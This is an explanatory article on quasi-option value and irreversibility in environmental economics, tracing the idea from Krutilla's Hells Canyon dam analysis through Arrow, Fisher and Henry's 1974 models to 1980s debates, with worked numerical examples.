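# Quasi-option value and irreversibility in environmental economics

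## Irreversible projects in cost-benefit analysis before 1974

In environmental economics, quasi-option value is the gain from being able to use later information. A decision-maker loses it by taking an irreversible step, such as flooding a canyon. A decision is irreversible if undoing it later is impossible or prohibitively expensive. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, derived the concept in 1974. It grew out of American disputes of the 1960s over dams and wilderness, in which economists found that their usual method of evaluating public projects left out the permanent loss of a natural site.

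### Judging a dam in the 1960s

The usual method was cost-benefit analysis, in which the analyst adds up what a project is worth to the people it affects, subtracts what it costs, and recommends it if the result is positive. In the United States the method had developed around water projects, whose standard benefits were electricity, flood control and navigation. Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti (1972), in *The Economics of Environmental Preservation*, explain that analysts valued a dam's electricity by taking the cost of getting the same power from the cheapest other source and subtracting the cost of getting it from the dam. They counted only this saving as the benefit because the region would have its power either way.

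Dams last for decades, and analysts discount their future benefits and costs. At 9 per cent a year, $100 due in ten years is worth about $42 today, because $42 invested at that rate would grow to about $100 by then.

Cost-benefit analysts also have to deal with unknown quantities. Suppose a dam gains $30 million if demand for power turns out high and loses $10 million if it turns out low, with even chances of each. Its expected value, the average of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is $10 million. A risk-neutral agency values this gamble the same as a certain $10 million, while a risk-averse one would accept a somewhat smaller certain sum instead. Analysts in the 1960s replaced unknown quantities with their expected values. Most cost-benefit studies still do this, according to *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's manual for analysts.

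A sunk cost is money that has been spent and cannot be recovered. If an agency has spent $40 million on a half-built dam, and spending another $20 million would complete it and yield power worth $25 million, the agency should finish the dam even though the project as a whole loses money. Before construction starts, the agency can still keep the $40 million, so the decision to commit is especially important.

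Bayesian updating is the statistical rule for revising probabilities when evidence arrives. It multiplies the probability of each possibility by the chance of seeing that evidence if the possibility were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. For example, a survey of electricity users might predict demand correctly 80 per cent of the time, whether demand will be high or low. If the two were equally likely before the survey, a report of high demand raises the probability of high demand from 50 to 80 per cent.

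Graham-Tomasi (1993), in *Quasi-Option Value*, defines the value of information as the difference between the best expected result a decision-maker can get with the information and the best without it. The dam above has an expected value of $22 million after an encouraging survey, so the agency builds it. After a discouraging survey the expected value is minus $2 million, so the agency doesn't build. The two findings are equally likely, so an agency that commissions the survey before deciding can expect $11 million. Without the survey it would expect $10 million, so the survey is worth $1 million. A survey that was right only 70 per cent of the time would be worth nothing, because the dam would have an expected value of $2 million even after a discouraging finding, and the agency would build it either way.

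### Krutilla and the price of a canyon

Hells Canyon, on the Snake River between Idaho and Oregon, is the deepest gorge in North America and well suited to generating hydroelectric power. In a 1958 book, John Krutilla, an economist at the research institute Resources for the Future, and Otto Eckstein compared the Army Corps of Engineers' plan for one massive dam there with the utility Idaho Power's plan for three smaller ones. They concluded that a hypothetical two-dam scheme would be better than either. In *The Environmental Turn in Natural Resource Economics*, Banzhaf (2016) notes that their book was at the frontier of cost-benefit analysis but still treated the beauty of the wild river as a consideration outside economic efficiency. Krutilla later conceded this with some regret.

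Krutilla changed his approach in 1967 with "Conservation Reconsidered", published in the *American Economic Review*. He argued that a developer who destroys a wild place uses up something people value, and that this is a cost like any other. He wrote that the survival of such a place is "a significant part of the real income" of many people, including people who would never go there but wanted it to exist. Economists came to call this last benefit existence value.

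Krutilla added two asymmetries to this. First, a society can dam a preserved canyon later but cannot restore a canyon it has dammed. Second, technical progress produces cheaper substitutes for a dam's electricity but cannot produce another canyon, so the value of development tends to fall over time and the value of preservation to rise. In a short magazine piece the same year, Krutilla (1967) described a political version of the problem. If a public agency sides with the majority each time it decides on a site, it will eventually use up every site that a minority prized.

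Three rival developers applied to the Federal Power Commission, which licensed dams, to build at High Mountain Sheep, further down the canyon, and the commission chose one of them. In 1967 the Supreme Court sent the case back and told the commission to consider whether anyone should build there at all. Krutilla presented these arguments when he testified in the new proceedings in 1969, and the calculations were published in 1972.

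Krutilla and Cicchetti (1972), in *Evaluating Benefits of Environmental Resources with Special Application to the Hells Canyon*, put the asymmetry of technical progress into the discounting formula. Let b₀ be a site's benefit in the base year, i the discount rate and a the yearly growth of the benefit. The present value of the preserved canyon is the sum, over all years t, of

b₀(1 + a)ᵗ / (1 + i)ᵗ

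so growth works against discounting. For the dam, cheaper power from elsewhere erodes the benefit at some rate r, and each year's term becomes

b₀ / [(1 + r)ᵗ(1 + i)ᵗ]

so the passage of time counts against it twice. The cost of power from steam plants had been falling by about 4.5 per cent a year for two decades. Allowing for further progress took only 5 to 10 per cent off the gross value of the dam's electricity, but it halved the net value, because steam power was already nearly as cheap. That left the dam with a present value of $13.8 million at a 9 per cent discount rate.

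Krutilla and Cicchetti calculated how large the benefit of preserving the canyon would have to be in its first year to match the dam's, so they did not have to price everything about the canyon. They assumed that demand for visits would grow by 10 per cent a year until the canyon reached its capacity for visitors in year 20, and that willingness to pay for a visit would rise by 5 per cent a year. Each dollar of first-year benefit then had a present value of $172.35. Dividing the dam's present value of $13.8 million by $172.35 gives a threshold of $80,122. State game agencies and the Forest Service had counted the anglers and hunters. At $5 for a day's fishing and $10 to $25 for a day's hunting, the recreation that the dam would destroy was worth $895,000 a year, about eleven times the threshold. An analyst following the older practice would have compared the same $895,000 with the dam's average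 annual benefit of $2.9 million and approved the dam.

The threshold moved between roughly $40,000 and $147,000 as Krutilla and Cicchetti varied the discount rate and the growth rates, so their conclusion held throughout the range they tried. But it depended heavily on growth, because a constant perpetual benefit of $895,000 a year would be worth about $9.9 million at 9 per cent, less than the dam. The case for the canyon therefore rested on a forecast of how much Americans would come to want wilderness, and how cheap other power would become, over half a century. Because compounding growth rates over such a long period can produce implausible figures, they checked that the implied values stayed believable. For example, the price of a visit in the final year corresponded to a fee of about $10 at the incomes of the day.

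Fisher and colleagues supplied the theory behind the calculation. Their planner chooses how much of an area to develop each year to maximise the present value of expected net benefits, under the constraint that developed land never returns to the wild. Without that constraint, the planner would adjust development each year to whatever level was best at the time. Because development can't be reversed, the planner should instead stop short of a peak in that level if a fall will follow soon, and forgo projects that would pay at today's benefits and costs. Where the value of preservation rises steadily relative to that of development, as they believed it did in Hells Canyon, the planner should build at once or not at all. These results don't depend on uncertainty, since a planner who foresaw the future perfectly would hold back for the same reason.

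### Weisbrod's option value

Krutilla and Cicchetti listed what the dam would destroy but left some items, including "option value", without a figure. They did not need those figures because recreation alone had settled the matter, but they warned that in a closer case the decision might depend on option value.

The term goes back to Weisbrod's *Collective-consumption services of individual-consumption goods* (1964). Weisbrod imagined a private park with a unique attraction, such as giant sequoias. The owner charges each visitor the most that visitor would pay and still cannot cover the costs. By the usual reasoning, the park should close. But some people who might want to visit later would pay to keep that possibility open, and the owner has no way to charge them. Weisbrod thought this demand would matter for goods that people buy rarely and unpredictably, that nobody can store, and that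 are very costly to bring back once production stops. His other examples included hospitals and urban transit.

Economists then disputed whether option value was a new value at all. Reiling and Anderson (1980) trace the dispute in *The Relevance of Option Value in Benefit-Cost Analysis*. Millard Long argued in 1967 that option value was only consumer's surplus, the difference between what a person would pay for something and what they do pay, so analysts who added it separately would count the same benefit twice. Cotton Lindsay answered that it was more like an insurance premium. Reiling and Anderson side mostly with Weisbrod, but they point out that if option value attaches to what a project destroys, it may also attach to what the project produces, which is awkward for conservationists.

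Cicchetti and Freeman (1971), in *Option Demand and Consumer Surplus*, turned the insurance idea into a formal model. The option price is the most a person would pay now, whatever happens later, to be sure that the park will be open. Option value is the option price minus the expected consumer's surplus. (It is called static option value below, to keep it apart from the idea of 1974.)

Suppose a woman has an income of 100 and her well-being is the square root of her income, a standard way of representing risk aversion. There is an even chance that she will want to visit the park next year, and if she does and finds it closed, the loss is as bad for her as losing 36 of income. Her expected surplus from an open park is half of 36, or 18. If the park closes, her well-being will be 8 (the square root of 64) if she wants to visit and 10 (the square root of 100) if she doesn't. The average is 9,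 the same as she would get from a guaranteed income of 81. She would therefore pay up to 19 to ensure that the park stays open, so her option value is 19 minus 18, or 1. Cicchetti and Freeman concluded that option value could never be negative, which would mean that analysts who used expected surplus had been undervaluing natural sites.

A year later, Schmalensee (1972) found in *Option demand and consumer's surplus* that option value could be positive, negative or zero. To see how it can be negative, suppose that when the same woman does not want to visit, her income is also lower, at 16, perhaps because she has lost her job. Her expected surplus is still 18 and she is as averse to risk as before, but she has to pay for the guarantee in either event, and paying hurts far more when she is poor. The most she would now offer is 9.75, so her option value is minus 8.25. In Schmalensee's analysis,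 option value is zero if people can insure at fair prices against changes in both their incomes and their tastes.

Anderson (1980), in *A Note on Option Value and the Expected Value of Consumer's Surplus*, later traced the disagreement to two assumptions. Cicchetti and Freeman had supposed that, if the park is open, a person with a given income is equally well off whether or not he or she wants it. They had also assumed, without saying so, that income is the same in every event. Under those conditions a given payment always reduces well-being by the same amount, and their result follows. Anderson judged the proof correct but of little practical use, since few real projects guarantee anyone a fixed level of well-being. That seems right, and it removed static option value as a general argument for preservation, because an analyst who does not know people's preferences cannot tell whether the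 correction is positive or negative. According to the OECD, the evidence also suggests that omitting option value causes no major error.

Krutilla's intuition that a planner should preserve the canyon because development is irreversible still had no proof. Static option value measured what risk-averse people would pay for a guarantee, so it did not apply to a risk-neutral planner. Fisher and colleagues did model a risk-neutral planner facing an irreversible choice, and they noted that a decision to preserve could be revised later, for example if energy costs stopped falling. But their planner optimised on current expectations and placed no value in advance on the chance to revise. Statisticians had been comparing the value of different experiments since David Blackwell's work of 1951, but nobody had yet modelled a planner who expects to learn more and can use that knowledge only if the canyon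 is still there.

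## 1974: Arrow, Fisher and Henry on the value of waiting to learn

Arrow and Fisher (1974) supplied that model in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. Kenneth Arrow had shared the Nobel prize in economics two years earlier, and Anthony Fisher had worked with Krutilla on the theory behind the Hells Canyon study. They started from the economist Allen Kneese's complaint that the pollution damage studies he had reviewed treated a matter of chance as if it were certain. Arrow and Fisher set out to show that uncertainty about a project's environmental costs can, in some important cases, reduce its net benefits, so that an efficient policy would restrict the project. Claude Henry, a French economist, also published two papers on the same problem in 1974.

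### Two decisions about one piece of land

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the simplest version of the model. In each of two periods, a planner chooses whether to develop a whole tract of wild land or leave it alone. Development is permanent, so the planner has a choice in the second period only if the land was left alone in the first.

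The planner knows what each choice would yield in the first period. The second-period benefits depend on θ (theta), a fact nobody knows yet, such as whether a plant on the land has a medical use or how highly people will come to value wilderness. B₁(0) is the first-period benefit of wild land, and B₁(1) is that of developed land after subtracting the environmental losses. B₂(0, θ) and B₂(1, θ) are the corresponding second-period benefits, discounted to the present. E[ ] means the expected value over the possible values of θ, and max{ } means the larger of the amounts in the braces.

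Suppose first that the planner will learn nothing about θ before the second decision. The planner may as well settle the whole plan today, and for the second period will pick whichever use of the land is better on average. Leaving the land wild for now is worth

V*(0) = B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

and developing it now is worth

V*(1) = B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)]

The planner develops if the second amount is larger.

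Now suppose that the planner will know θ by the start of the second period. A planner who has kept the land wild can then compare the actual benefits and choose the better use. Nobody can say today which use that will be, but the planner can average the better result over all the possibilities:

V(0) = B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}]

Developing now is worth the same as before, so V(1) = V*(1). The planner will learn θ in this case too, but can no longer act on it.

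The two formulas for wild land contain the same benefits and the same probabilities, and differ only in the order of two steps. Without learning, the planner averages first and then chooses. With learning, the planner chooses first, separately for each possible θ, and the average comes afterwards. Quasi-option value is the difference this makes:

QOV = V(0) − V*(0) = E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}] − max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

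According to Fisher, the authors added "quasi" to distinguish their concept from the static option value of Cicchetti and Freeman.

### The valley example

Suppose the land is a valley, and developing it now yields $15 million in the first period. In the second period, a developed valley yields $60 million if things turn out well and loses $40 million if they turn out badly, and the two outcomes are equally likely. A wild valley yields nothing in either period, so each figure is the advantage of development over preservation.

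The developed valley yields 10 on average in the second period, so developing now is worth 15 + 10 = 25. A planner who waits but learns nothing will develop in the second period, because 10 is better than zero. Waiting is therefore worth 10, and this planner should develop at once.

A planner who will learn the truth in time can wait before deciding. If the outlook is good, the planner develops and gets 60. If it is bad, the planner leaves the valley alone and gets zero. The average is 30, which is more than 25, so the planner should now wait. Quasi-option value is 30 − 10 = 20.

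The valley is the same in both cases, and the planner who expects to learn is no more pessimistic than the other. Both think that a developed valley would yield 10 on average, and the planner who waits will end up developing half the time. Graham-Tomasi similarly argues, in the 1993 chapter on quasi-option value, that the prospect of better research on the value of tropical rainforests is a reason to conserve more of them now, even though the research may show that they are worth less than people believe.

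An analyst who replaces the uncertain yield with its expected value of 10 will recommend immediate development and lose 5, the difference between 30 and 25. Fisher admits he has also taken this common shortcut.

The result also depends on the development being permanent. If the planner could restore the valley at no cost, developing now would bring in 15 and leave the second-period choice open, for a total of 15 + 30 = 45, and there would be no reason to wait. Mäler (2002), in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, notes that the analyst can then ignore the prospect of better information when making the decision. If restoration cost 20, the planner would pay for it whenever the outlook turned out bad, and developing now would be worth 35, still more than the 30 from waiting. Waiting is better only when restoration costs more than 30.

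### Why the difference is never negative

Whatever θ turns out to be, the better of the two uses yields at least as much as either development or preservation. The average yield of the better use is therefore at least as large as development's average yield or preservation's, whichever is greater, so quasi-option value cannot be negative.

Fisher derives this from Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function (one whose graph never bends downwards) is at least as large as the function's value at the average. Taking the larger of two amounts is a convex operation. In the valley example, the planner gets the yield when it is positive and zero when it is negative, so the graph of the second-period result is flat and then turns upwards. The result at the average yield of 10 is 10, but the average result over the two possible yields is 30, because the planner collects the full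 positive yield and avoids the loss from the negative one.

A planner who expects news can ignore it and do what looked best beforehand, which gives the same result as having no news. Acting on the news can only improve that result.

Quasi-option value is zero when no possible news would change the second decision. If the valley yielded either 18 or 2, again 10 on average, the planner would develop it in the second period whatever the news, and so would gain nothing by waiting. Similarly, according to the OECD manual, ignorance that nobody can resolve gives no reason for delay. If the yield were instead 110 or −90, still 10 on average, waiting for the news would be worth 55 and quasi-option value would rise to 45. An analyst who works only with the average would treat all three valleys alike.

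The proof does not assume risk aversion. Its formulas only average amounts of money, so they hold for a risk-neutral planner. Before 1974, theorists tended to treat a preference for keeping options open as a form of risk aversion, according to Denant-Boèmont's *Analyse coûts-avantages et flexibilité des choix techniques en transport public* (1994), a French article on choosing transport systems.

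The result still holds for a risk-averse planner. Fisher points out that if the benefits are measured in units of well-being, the same formulas describe someone who maximises expected utility. In the valley example, a risk-averse planner has more reason to wait than a risk-neutral one, because waiting for the news leads to a total of 60 or zero, which has a higher average and a narrower spread than the 75 or −25 from developing now.

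### When to develop anyway

If the first-period gain were 25 instead of 15, developing now would be worth 25 + 10 = 35. Waiting for the news would still be worth 30, and quasi-option value would still be 20. The planner should develop at once, even though development is permanent and the news will soon arrive. Arrow and Fisher accepted this. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled*, quote the 1974 paper's statement that irreversibility reduces the benefits of a project, "which are then balanced against costs in the usual way".

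In the table, "best choice" assumes that the planner will learn the truth before the second period.

| Gain now | Later yield (even chances) | Develop now | Wait, no news | Wait for news | Quasi-option value | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 60 or −40 | 25 | 10 | 30 | 20 | Wait |
| 25 | 60 or −40 | 35 | 10 | 30 | 20 | Develop |
| 15 | 18 or 2 | 25 | 10 | 10 | 0 | Develop |
| 15 | 110 or −90 | 25 | 10 | 55 | 45 | Wait |
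| 15 | 30 or −40 | 10 | 0 | 15 | 15 | Wait |

With the original yields of 60 and −40, the planner should wait if the first-period gain is below 20 and develop if it is above 20. An analyst who relies on expected values develops for any gain above zero, which is a mistake when the gain is between zero and 20. The loss from this mistake is larger when the gain is smaller, rising from 5 with a gain of 15 to 19 with a gain of 1.

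Mäler draws the problem as a decision tree and finds the same pattern. If a planner would preserve the land without any prospect of news, the prospect of news never changes that decision. If a planner would develop even with news on the way, the same planner would also develop without it. In between lies a range of benefits for which the planner should preserve the land only if news is coming. (Mäler's figure for quasi-option value starts from land that stays wild in both periods, which for the valley would give 30 instead of 20. The lower figure follows Arrow and Fisher's comparison, because without news this planner would have developed the valley in the second period anyway.)

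The threshold of 20 depends only on the bad outcome. In the good outcome, the valley yields 60 in the second period whether the planner developed it early or late. Waiting gives up the first-period gain but avoids an even chance of losing 40, which is worth 20. Fisher and Hanemann's algebra gives the same rule. Reducing the good outcome from 60 to 30, as in the last row of the table, leaves the threshold at 20. Quasi-option value falls to 15, though, because the average yield is now −5 and a planner without news would no longer develop in the second period.

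Quasi-option value is the amount by which an analysis that ignores learning understates the net advantage of waiting. In the original example, such an analysis puts the net advantage at 10 − 25 = −15, but with learning it is 30 − 25 = 5, so quasi-option value is 20. Raising the first-period gain to 25 lowers the net advantage to 30 − 35 = −5 but leaves quasi-option value at 20, so a positive quasi-option value does not by itself show that waiting is better.

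### A shadow tax on development

The analyst can correct the error by still using expected values but subtracting quasi-option value from the value of developing now. Fisher and Hanemann explain quasi-option value as a shadow tax on development, meaning a cost that the analyst includes in the calculation although nobody pays it. For the valley, the analyst compares 10 for waiting with 25 − 20 = 5 for developing, and correctly waits. When the first-period gain is 25, the analyst compares 10 with 35 − 20 = 15, and correctly develops.

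Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, interprets the tax as the expected loss from cases where the planner has developed the land, wants to undo the development and cannot. For the valley, there is an even chance of such a case and the loss is 40, so the tax is 20. This interpretation applies when development looks better on average, as it does here. In the last row of the table, preservation looks better on average, so the tax of 15 is instead the expected gain from being able to develop after good news.

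Fisher and Hanemann credit the tax to Arrow and Fisher. Graham-Tomasi finds it in Krutilla and Fisher's 1975 book, and quotes the 1974 paper as describing quasi-option value only as "a reduction in net benefits from development". The two descriptions give the same number if the planner must develop all or none of the land.

To find out that the tax should be 20, the analyst has to calculate the value of waiting with and without the news, and that calculation already gives the right decision, so the tax saves no work. It is more useful for explaining how the usual method errs. An analyst who ignores learning can approve too much irreversible development but, under the assumptions of the model, never too little.

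### Henry and the irreversibility effect

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used a different example, a planned ring motorway around Paris that might run through public forests. Henry considered a decision irreversible if it greatly reduces the choices available later.

Henry examined what happens when an analyst replaces every random quantity in a problem with its expected value, which gives a "certain equivalent" of the problem. In the 1950s Herbert Simon and Henri Theil had each shown that this shortcut leads to the correct first decision in a class of problems where the payoffs are quadratic and nothing restricts later adjustments. The second condition fails for cutting down a forest, which can be done later but not undone. Henry proved that in such cases the shortcut leads to irreversible decisions more often than it should, even if the decision-maker is neutral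 towards risk.

For the valley, the certain equivalent is a development that yields 15 now and exactly 10 later. Developing at once is the right choice in that problem, but it is a mistake to apply the same answer to a valley that will later yield either 60 or −40.

Henry called this result the irreversibility effect. *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) describes it as the claim that a rational person who expects to learn more before making later choices will take a less irreversible position today. The claim covers partial improvements in information as well as the difference between knowing nothing and knowing everything.

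Suppose the news about the valley is correct only 80 per cent of the time. After good news the expected yield of development is 0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 40 = 40, and after bad news it is 0.2 × 60 − 0.8 × 40 = −20. The planner will develop only after good news, which comes half the time, so waiting is worth 20. That is less than the 25 from developing now, so the planner should not wait. If the news is correct 90 per cent of the time, waiting is worth 25, the same as developing now. At 95 per cent it is worth 27.5, so waiting is better. At 60 per cent or less the news is too weak to change the second decision, and waiting is worth only 10.

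Developing now is worth 25 in all of these cases, because a planner who has already developed cannot use the news. Better information raises the value of waiting or leaves it unchanged, since the planner can ignore the extra information. It can therefore move this planner from developing to waiting, but never from waiting to developing. This is the irreversibility effect for an all-or-nothing choice.

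Authors use different terms. Henry's *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (1974), the second paper of that year, omits the "quasi", and many later economists do too. Denant-Boèmont calls the net advantage of waiting, which can be negative, the "irreversibility effect", and uses "option value" for the quantity that is never negative.

### What the proof assumes

Arrow and Fisher's result is a theorem, so any dispute about applying it concerns whether a real decision meets its conditions, some of which are easy to overlook.

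- The same planner makes both decisions and has the same aims each time. Waiting is worth 30 only if whoever decides in the second period will develop the valley after good news and leave it alone after bad news. If that person would develop regardless, waiting is worth 10, as it was without any news.

- The planner learns for free, and learns just as much whether or not development has begun. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, defend this independent learning with the example of a perennial wild relative of corn, immune to several major corn viruses, which a deliberate search turned up in the mountains of Jalisco in Mexico. Research of that kind does not require anyone to plough the land, and ploughing it would have destroyed the plant. But research costs money, and the valley's planner should pay no more than 5 for the news, because developing at once is already worth 25. If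 only development can produce the information, as with exploratory oil wells, there is a stronger case for starting some of it now.

- The planner develops everything or nothing. In the original model this follows from the assumption that benefits are linear, so that each additional hectare of development adds the same amount as the one before. If the first hectare is worth developing, so is the last. Fisher and Hanemann say that they keep the assumption mainly because it gives unambiguous results. When a planner can choose any amount of development, better information does not always call for less of it.

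- The option survives the wait. The valley must still be wild when the news arrives, and developing it must still be possible on the same terms. The model contains no fire that could destroy the valley in the meantime, and no rival who could develop it first.

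## The 1980s: what the quantity measures, and learning that requires acting

Arrow and Fisher had shown how to calculate quasi-option value, but in the 1980s economists still disagreed about what it measured. They compared it with the value of information, which statisticians already knew how to calculate, and argued over whether it could be negative. They also questioned the assumption that a planner learns as much by leaving the land alone as by developing it.

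### A conditional value of information

Conrad argued in *Information, Option, and Existence Value* (1979) that the value of information underlies both option value and existence value. In *Quasi-Option Value and the Expected Value of Information* (1980), Conrad equated quasi-option value with the expected value of information.

In the valley example, the news is worth 5, because it raises the planner's best expected result from 25 to 30, but quasi-option value is 20.

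Michael Hanemann explained the difference in *Information and the concept of option value* (1989), which had circulated as a working paper since 1982. Quasi-option value is what the news is worth to a planner who is committed to leaving the land wild in the first period. That planner gets 30 with the news and 10 without it. The valley's planner can get more than 10 without the news by developing now, so the news is worth less to that planner.

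In their 1989 paper on option value, Fisher and Hanemann restate the definition as the amount a planner would pay for information that arrives before the second decision, assuming the planner does not develop at the first. The valley's planner would pay 20 with that assumption and 5 without it.

They also show that quasi-option value is never smaller than the value of information in the whole problem. If the planner would wait with or without news, the two values are equal. This would happen in the valley if developing in the first period lost 5 instead of gaining 15, because developing now would then be worth only 5. If the news changes the first decision from developing to waiting, as in the original example, quasi-option value is larger. If the planner would develop at once in any case, the news is worth nothing, but quasi-option value can still be positive. With a first-period gain of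 25, for example, it is still 20.

Conrad's equation holds in the first case. Graham-Tomasi points out that Conrad implicitly assumed the planner would preserve the land with or without news, which is why the two values were equal in Conrad's numerical example. Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, also noted that the two values differ in general, "contrary to recent claims in the literature".

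The difference matters to an agency deciding how much to spend on research. If the valley's planner treated quasi-option value as the spending limit, the agency might pay 20 for a study that improves its expected result by only 5. The OECD manual defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. This definition is correct as long as the reader remembers that it assumes the delay.

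Hanemann warned that some of these conclusions change when a planner can develop part of the land. Suppose the planner can develop any fraction d of the valley, for a first-period gain of 25d − 10d². Developing the whole valley still yields 15, but the first hectares add more than the last. A planner who expects no news develops everything, as before. A planner who expects news develops only a quarter, because beyond that point another hectare adds less to the first-period gain than to the expected loss from a bad outcome.

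The shadow tax and the value of information are no longer the same number. The tax that would lead a planner without news to stop at a quarter is charged at a rate of 20 for the whole valley, or 5 for a quarter of it. The value of the news depends on how much land is still wild when it arrives. It is 20 if the planner has developed nothing, 15 after developing a quarter, and zero after developing everything. In 1985 Graham-Tomasi proposed calling the tax "quasi-option tax" and keeping "quasi-option value" for the change in net benefits. By the 1993 survey, Graham-Tomasi had come to prefer "quasi-option value" for the tax, because the tax is more closely tied to the irreversibility effect.

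### Freeman's negative values

Freeman, who had worked with Cicchetti on static option value, objected in *The quasi-option value of irreversible development* (1984) that quasi-option value can be negative. His model has the same structure as the valley example. Development brings a known gain G in the first period. In the second period it yields a benefit H with probability p, or a loss L with probability 1 − p, and the average is positive.

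Waiting for the news is worth pH, and developing now is worth G + pH − (1 − p)L. Freeman took quasi-option value to be the difference between them:

(1 − p)L − G

For the valley this is 5, or −5 if the first-period gain is 25.

Fisher and Hanemann replied that Freeman had calculated the net benefit of preservation, which everyone agreed could be negative. An analyst who ignores learning estimates that net benefit as −G. Quasi-option value is only the correction to this estimate. It equals (1 − p)L, which cannot be negative.

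Fisher and Hanemann were right about what Arrow and Fisher had defined, but their reply doesn't change what any planner should do, because Freeman's figure is positive exactly when waiting is better. The name mattered because "quasi-option value can be negative" sounds as if the prospect of learning could count against preservation, which it cannot do when learning is independent and the choice is all-or-nothing.

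### Counting it once

The two sides agreed on how an analyst should use the concept. Freeman had written that quasi-option value is "not a magnitude which can be estimated separately", and that it is a product of a well-structured analysis, not an input to it. Fisher and Hanemann accepted this and contrasted quasi-option value with existence value. An analyst who has counted only the recreation benefits of a canyon needs to add its existence value, which is a separate benefit, but quasi-option value is not a further benefit to add.

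In the valley example, an analyst who allows for learning values waiting at 30. That figure already includes the quasi-option value of 20, so adding it again would count it twice. If the first-period gain were 25, developing now would be worth 35 and would be the right choice, but an analyst who double-counted would value waiting at 50 and reject the project. Quasi-option value should be added only when the analysis has replaced the uncertain yields with their averages. Fisher and Hanemann defended the concept because many analysts do this.

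An economist therefore can't find the quasi-option value of a canyon by asking visitors what the canyon is worth to them. The value also depends on what researchers could discover, whether they would discover it in time, and what the planner would then do. For the same canyon, quasi-option value would be zero if the results were due a year after the second decision instead of a year before it.

### When only development reveals the facts

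Freeman's second objection, which Miller and Lad (1984) raised independently in *Flexibility, learning, and irreversibility in environmental decisions*, was that a planner can sometimes learn the truth only by carrying out some of the development. If this were true of the valley, a planner who waited would learn nothing by the second period, and waiting would be worth 10 instead of 30.

Fisher and Hanemann agreed that their conclusions do not apply when learning requires acting, which they called dependent learning. They thought it was clear without algebra that dependent learning strengthens the case for some development, but they doubted that it was common in the disputes economists had been studying. Joshua Gans's recent model of AI adoption depends on the same distinction between learning that requires acting and learning that does not.

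Their example of dependent learning was oil off the coast of California. Companies drill exploratory wells to find out whether the rock formations under the seabed hold enough oil to be worth extracting. Here the unknown is the benefit of development. Fisher and Hanemann argued that in most disputes over wild land, the main unknown is what development would destroy, such as plants with medicinal properties, which biologists can study without clearing the land. A proposal to develop the land may prompt someone to pay for the research, but the information still comes from the research.

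Graham-Tomasi adds that people often learn more by conserving a resource, since biologists, for example, can't study a forest that is gone. This strengthens the case for caution.

This division between the benefits of development and its environmental costs is useful but has exceptions, because some environmental damage becomes clear only once a project is running. For example, biologists may not be able to predict how the fish in a river will respond to a dam until it is built. Fisher and Hanemann treated the type of learning as a question of fact that the analyst has to settle for each case.

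Fisher and Krutilla describe a dispute of the time that involved both kinds of uncertainty. The Wilderness Act of 1964 allowed mineral exploration in protected areas of the United States until the end of 1983. As the deadline approached, mining and energy companies pressed to get in before it and to have it removed. New drilling technology had made the Overthrust Belt, a geological region of the Rocky Mountains, a promising source of gas and possibly oil. Existing and proposed wilderness areas covered only about 5 per cent of the belt, so Fisher and Krutilla argued that companies could explore the rest, together with other public land, for a very long time. The case suggests that it matters both whether someone must drill to learn and whether they must drill in the place worth protecting.

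### How much development it takes to learn

If a planner does have to develop in order to learn, the next question is how much development is needed. Fisher and Hanemann call the relationship between the amount of development and the information it produces the "information production function". Freeman had assumed an extreme form of this function, in which a planner learns nothing without development and everything from any amount of it, however small.

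Suppose the valley's planner will learn the truth by developing a fraction c of the valley in the first period, and will learn nothing by developing less. This pilot project brings in 15c at once. If the outlook turns out good, the planner develops the rest, and the whole valley yields 60. If it turns out bad, the planner stops, but cannot restore the developed part and loses 40c. The pilot is therefore worth

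15c + ½(60) − ½(40c) = 30 − 5c

Developing the whole valley now is worth 25, and doing nothing in the first period is worth 10. A pilot on a tenth of the valley is worth 29.5, and a pilot on half of it is worth 27.5. A pilot is worth more than full development whenever c is less than 1, and the planner has no reason to make the pilot larger than necessary.

Under Freeman's assumption, the planner could make the pilot tiny and leave almost all of the valley wild, while an analyst who ignored learning would develop the whole valley at once. So even when only development reveals the facts, accounting for learning can greatly reduce development in the first period. Fisher and Hanemann write in the abstract of the published version of their reply that the finding of a positive quasi-option value is "surprisingly robust" to different assumptions about learning.

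They did not claim that this always happens. Suppose that developing the valley brings no gain in the first period and later yields either 30 or −40. Full development now is worth −5, so an analyst who ignored learning would leave the valley alone, which is worth zero. But a pilot is worth 15 − 20c, which is positive if c is below three quarters. An analyst who realises that development produces information will therefore recommend more development.

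Some projects can't be tried on a small scale. If the planner must develop the whole valley to learn anything, c is 1, and no decision is left to make by the time the planner learns the truth. In the original example, the choice is then between 25 for full development and 10 for doing nothing, so the planner should develop.

In other cases the information improves as development proceeds. A pilot is then worth the developed fraction of 25, the value of full development, plus the remaining fraction's share of the value of waiting for equally accurate news. If developing a tenth of the valley produces news that is correct 95 per cent of the time, the pilot is worth 2.5 for the developed tenth and 24.75 for the rest, or 27.25 in total. If developing two fifths would make the planner certain, the larger pilot would be worth 28 and would be the better choice.

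Now suppose that accuracy rises in a straight line, from 50 per cent with nothing developed (no better than tossing a coin) to 100 per cent with everything developed. The best pilot then covers nine tenths of the valley and is worth 25.25, hardly more than developing the whole valley. A small pilot is valuable only if the planner can learn most of what there is to learn from the first few hectares. This is why Fisher and Hanemann concluded that the right policy under dependent learning depends on how quickly the returns to further development diminish.

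These calculations assume that a pilot on a tenth of the valley puts only a tenth of it at risk. In a wild area, the roads and traffic that come with a pilot may do permanent damage far beyond the site. If the pilot spoiled a third of the valley, so that the loss in a bad outcome was a third of 40, it would be worth about 24.8, slightly less than developing everything at once.

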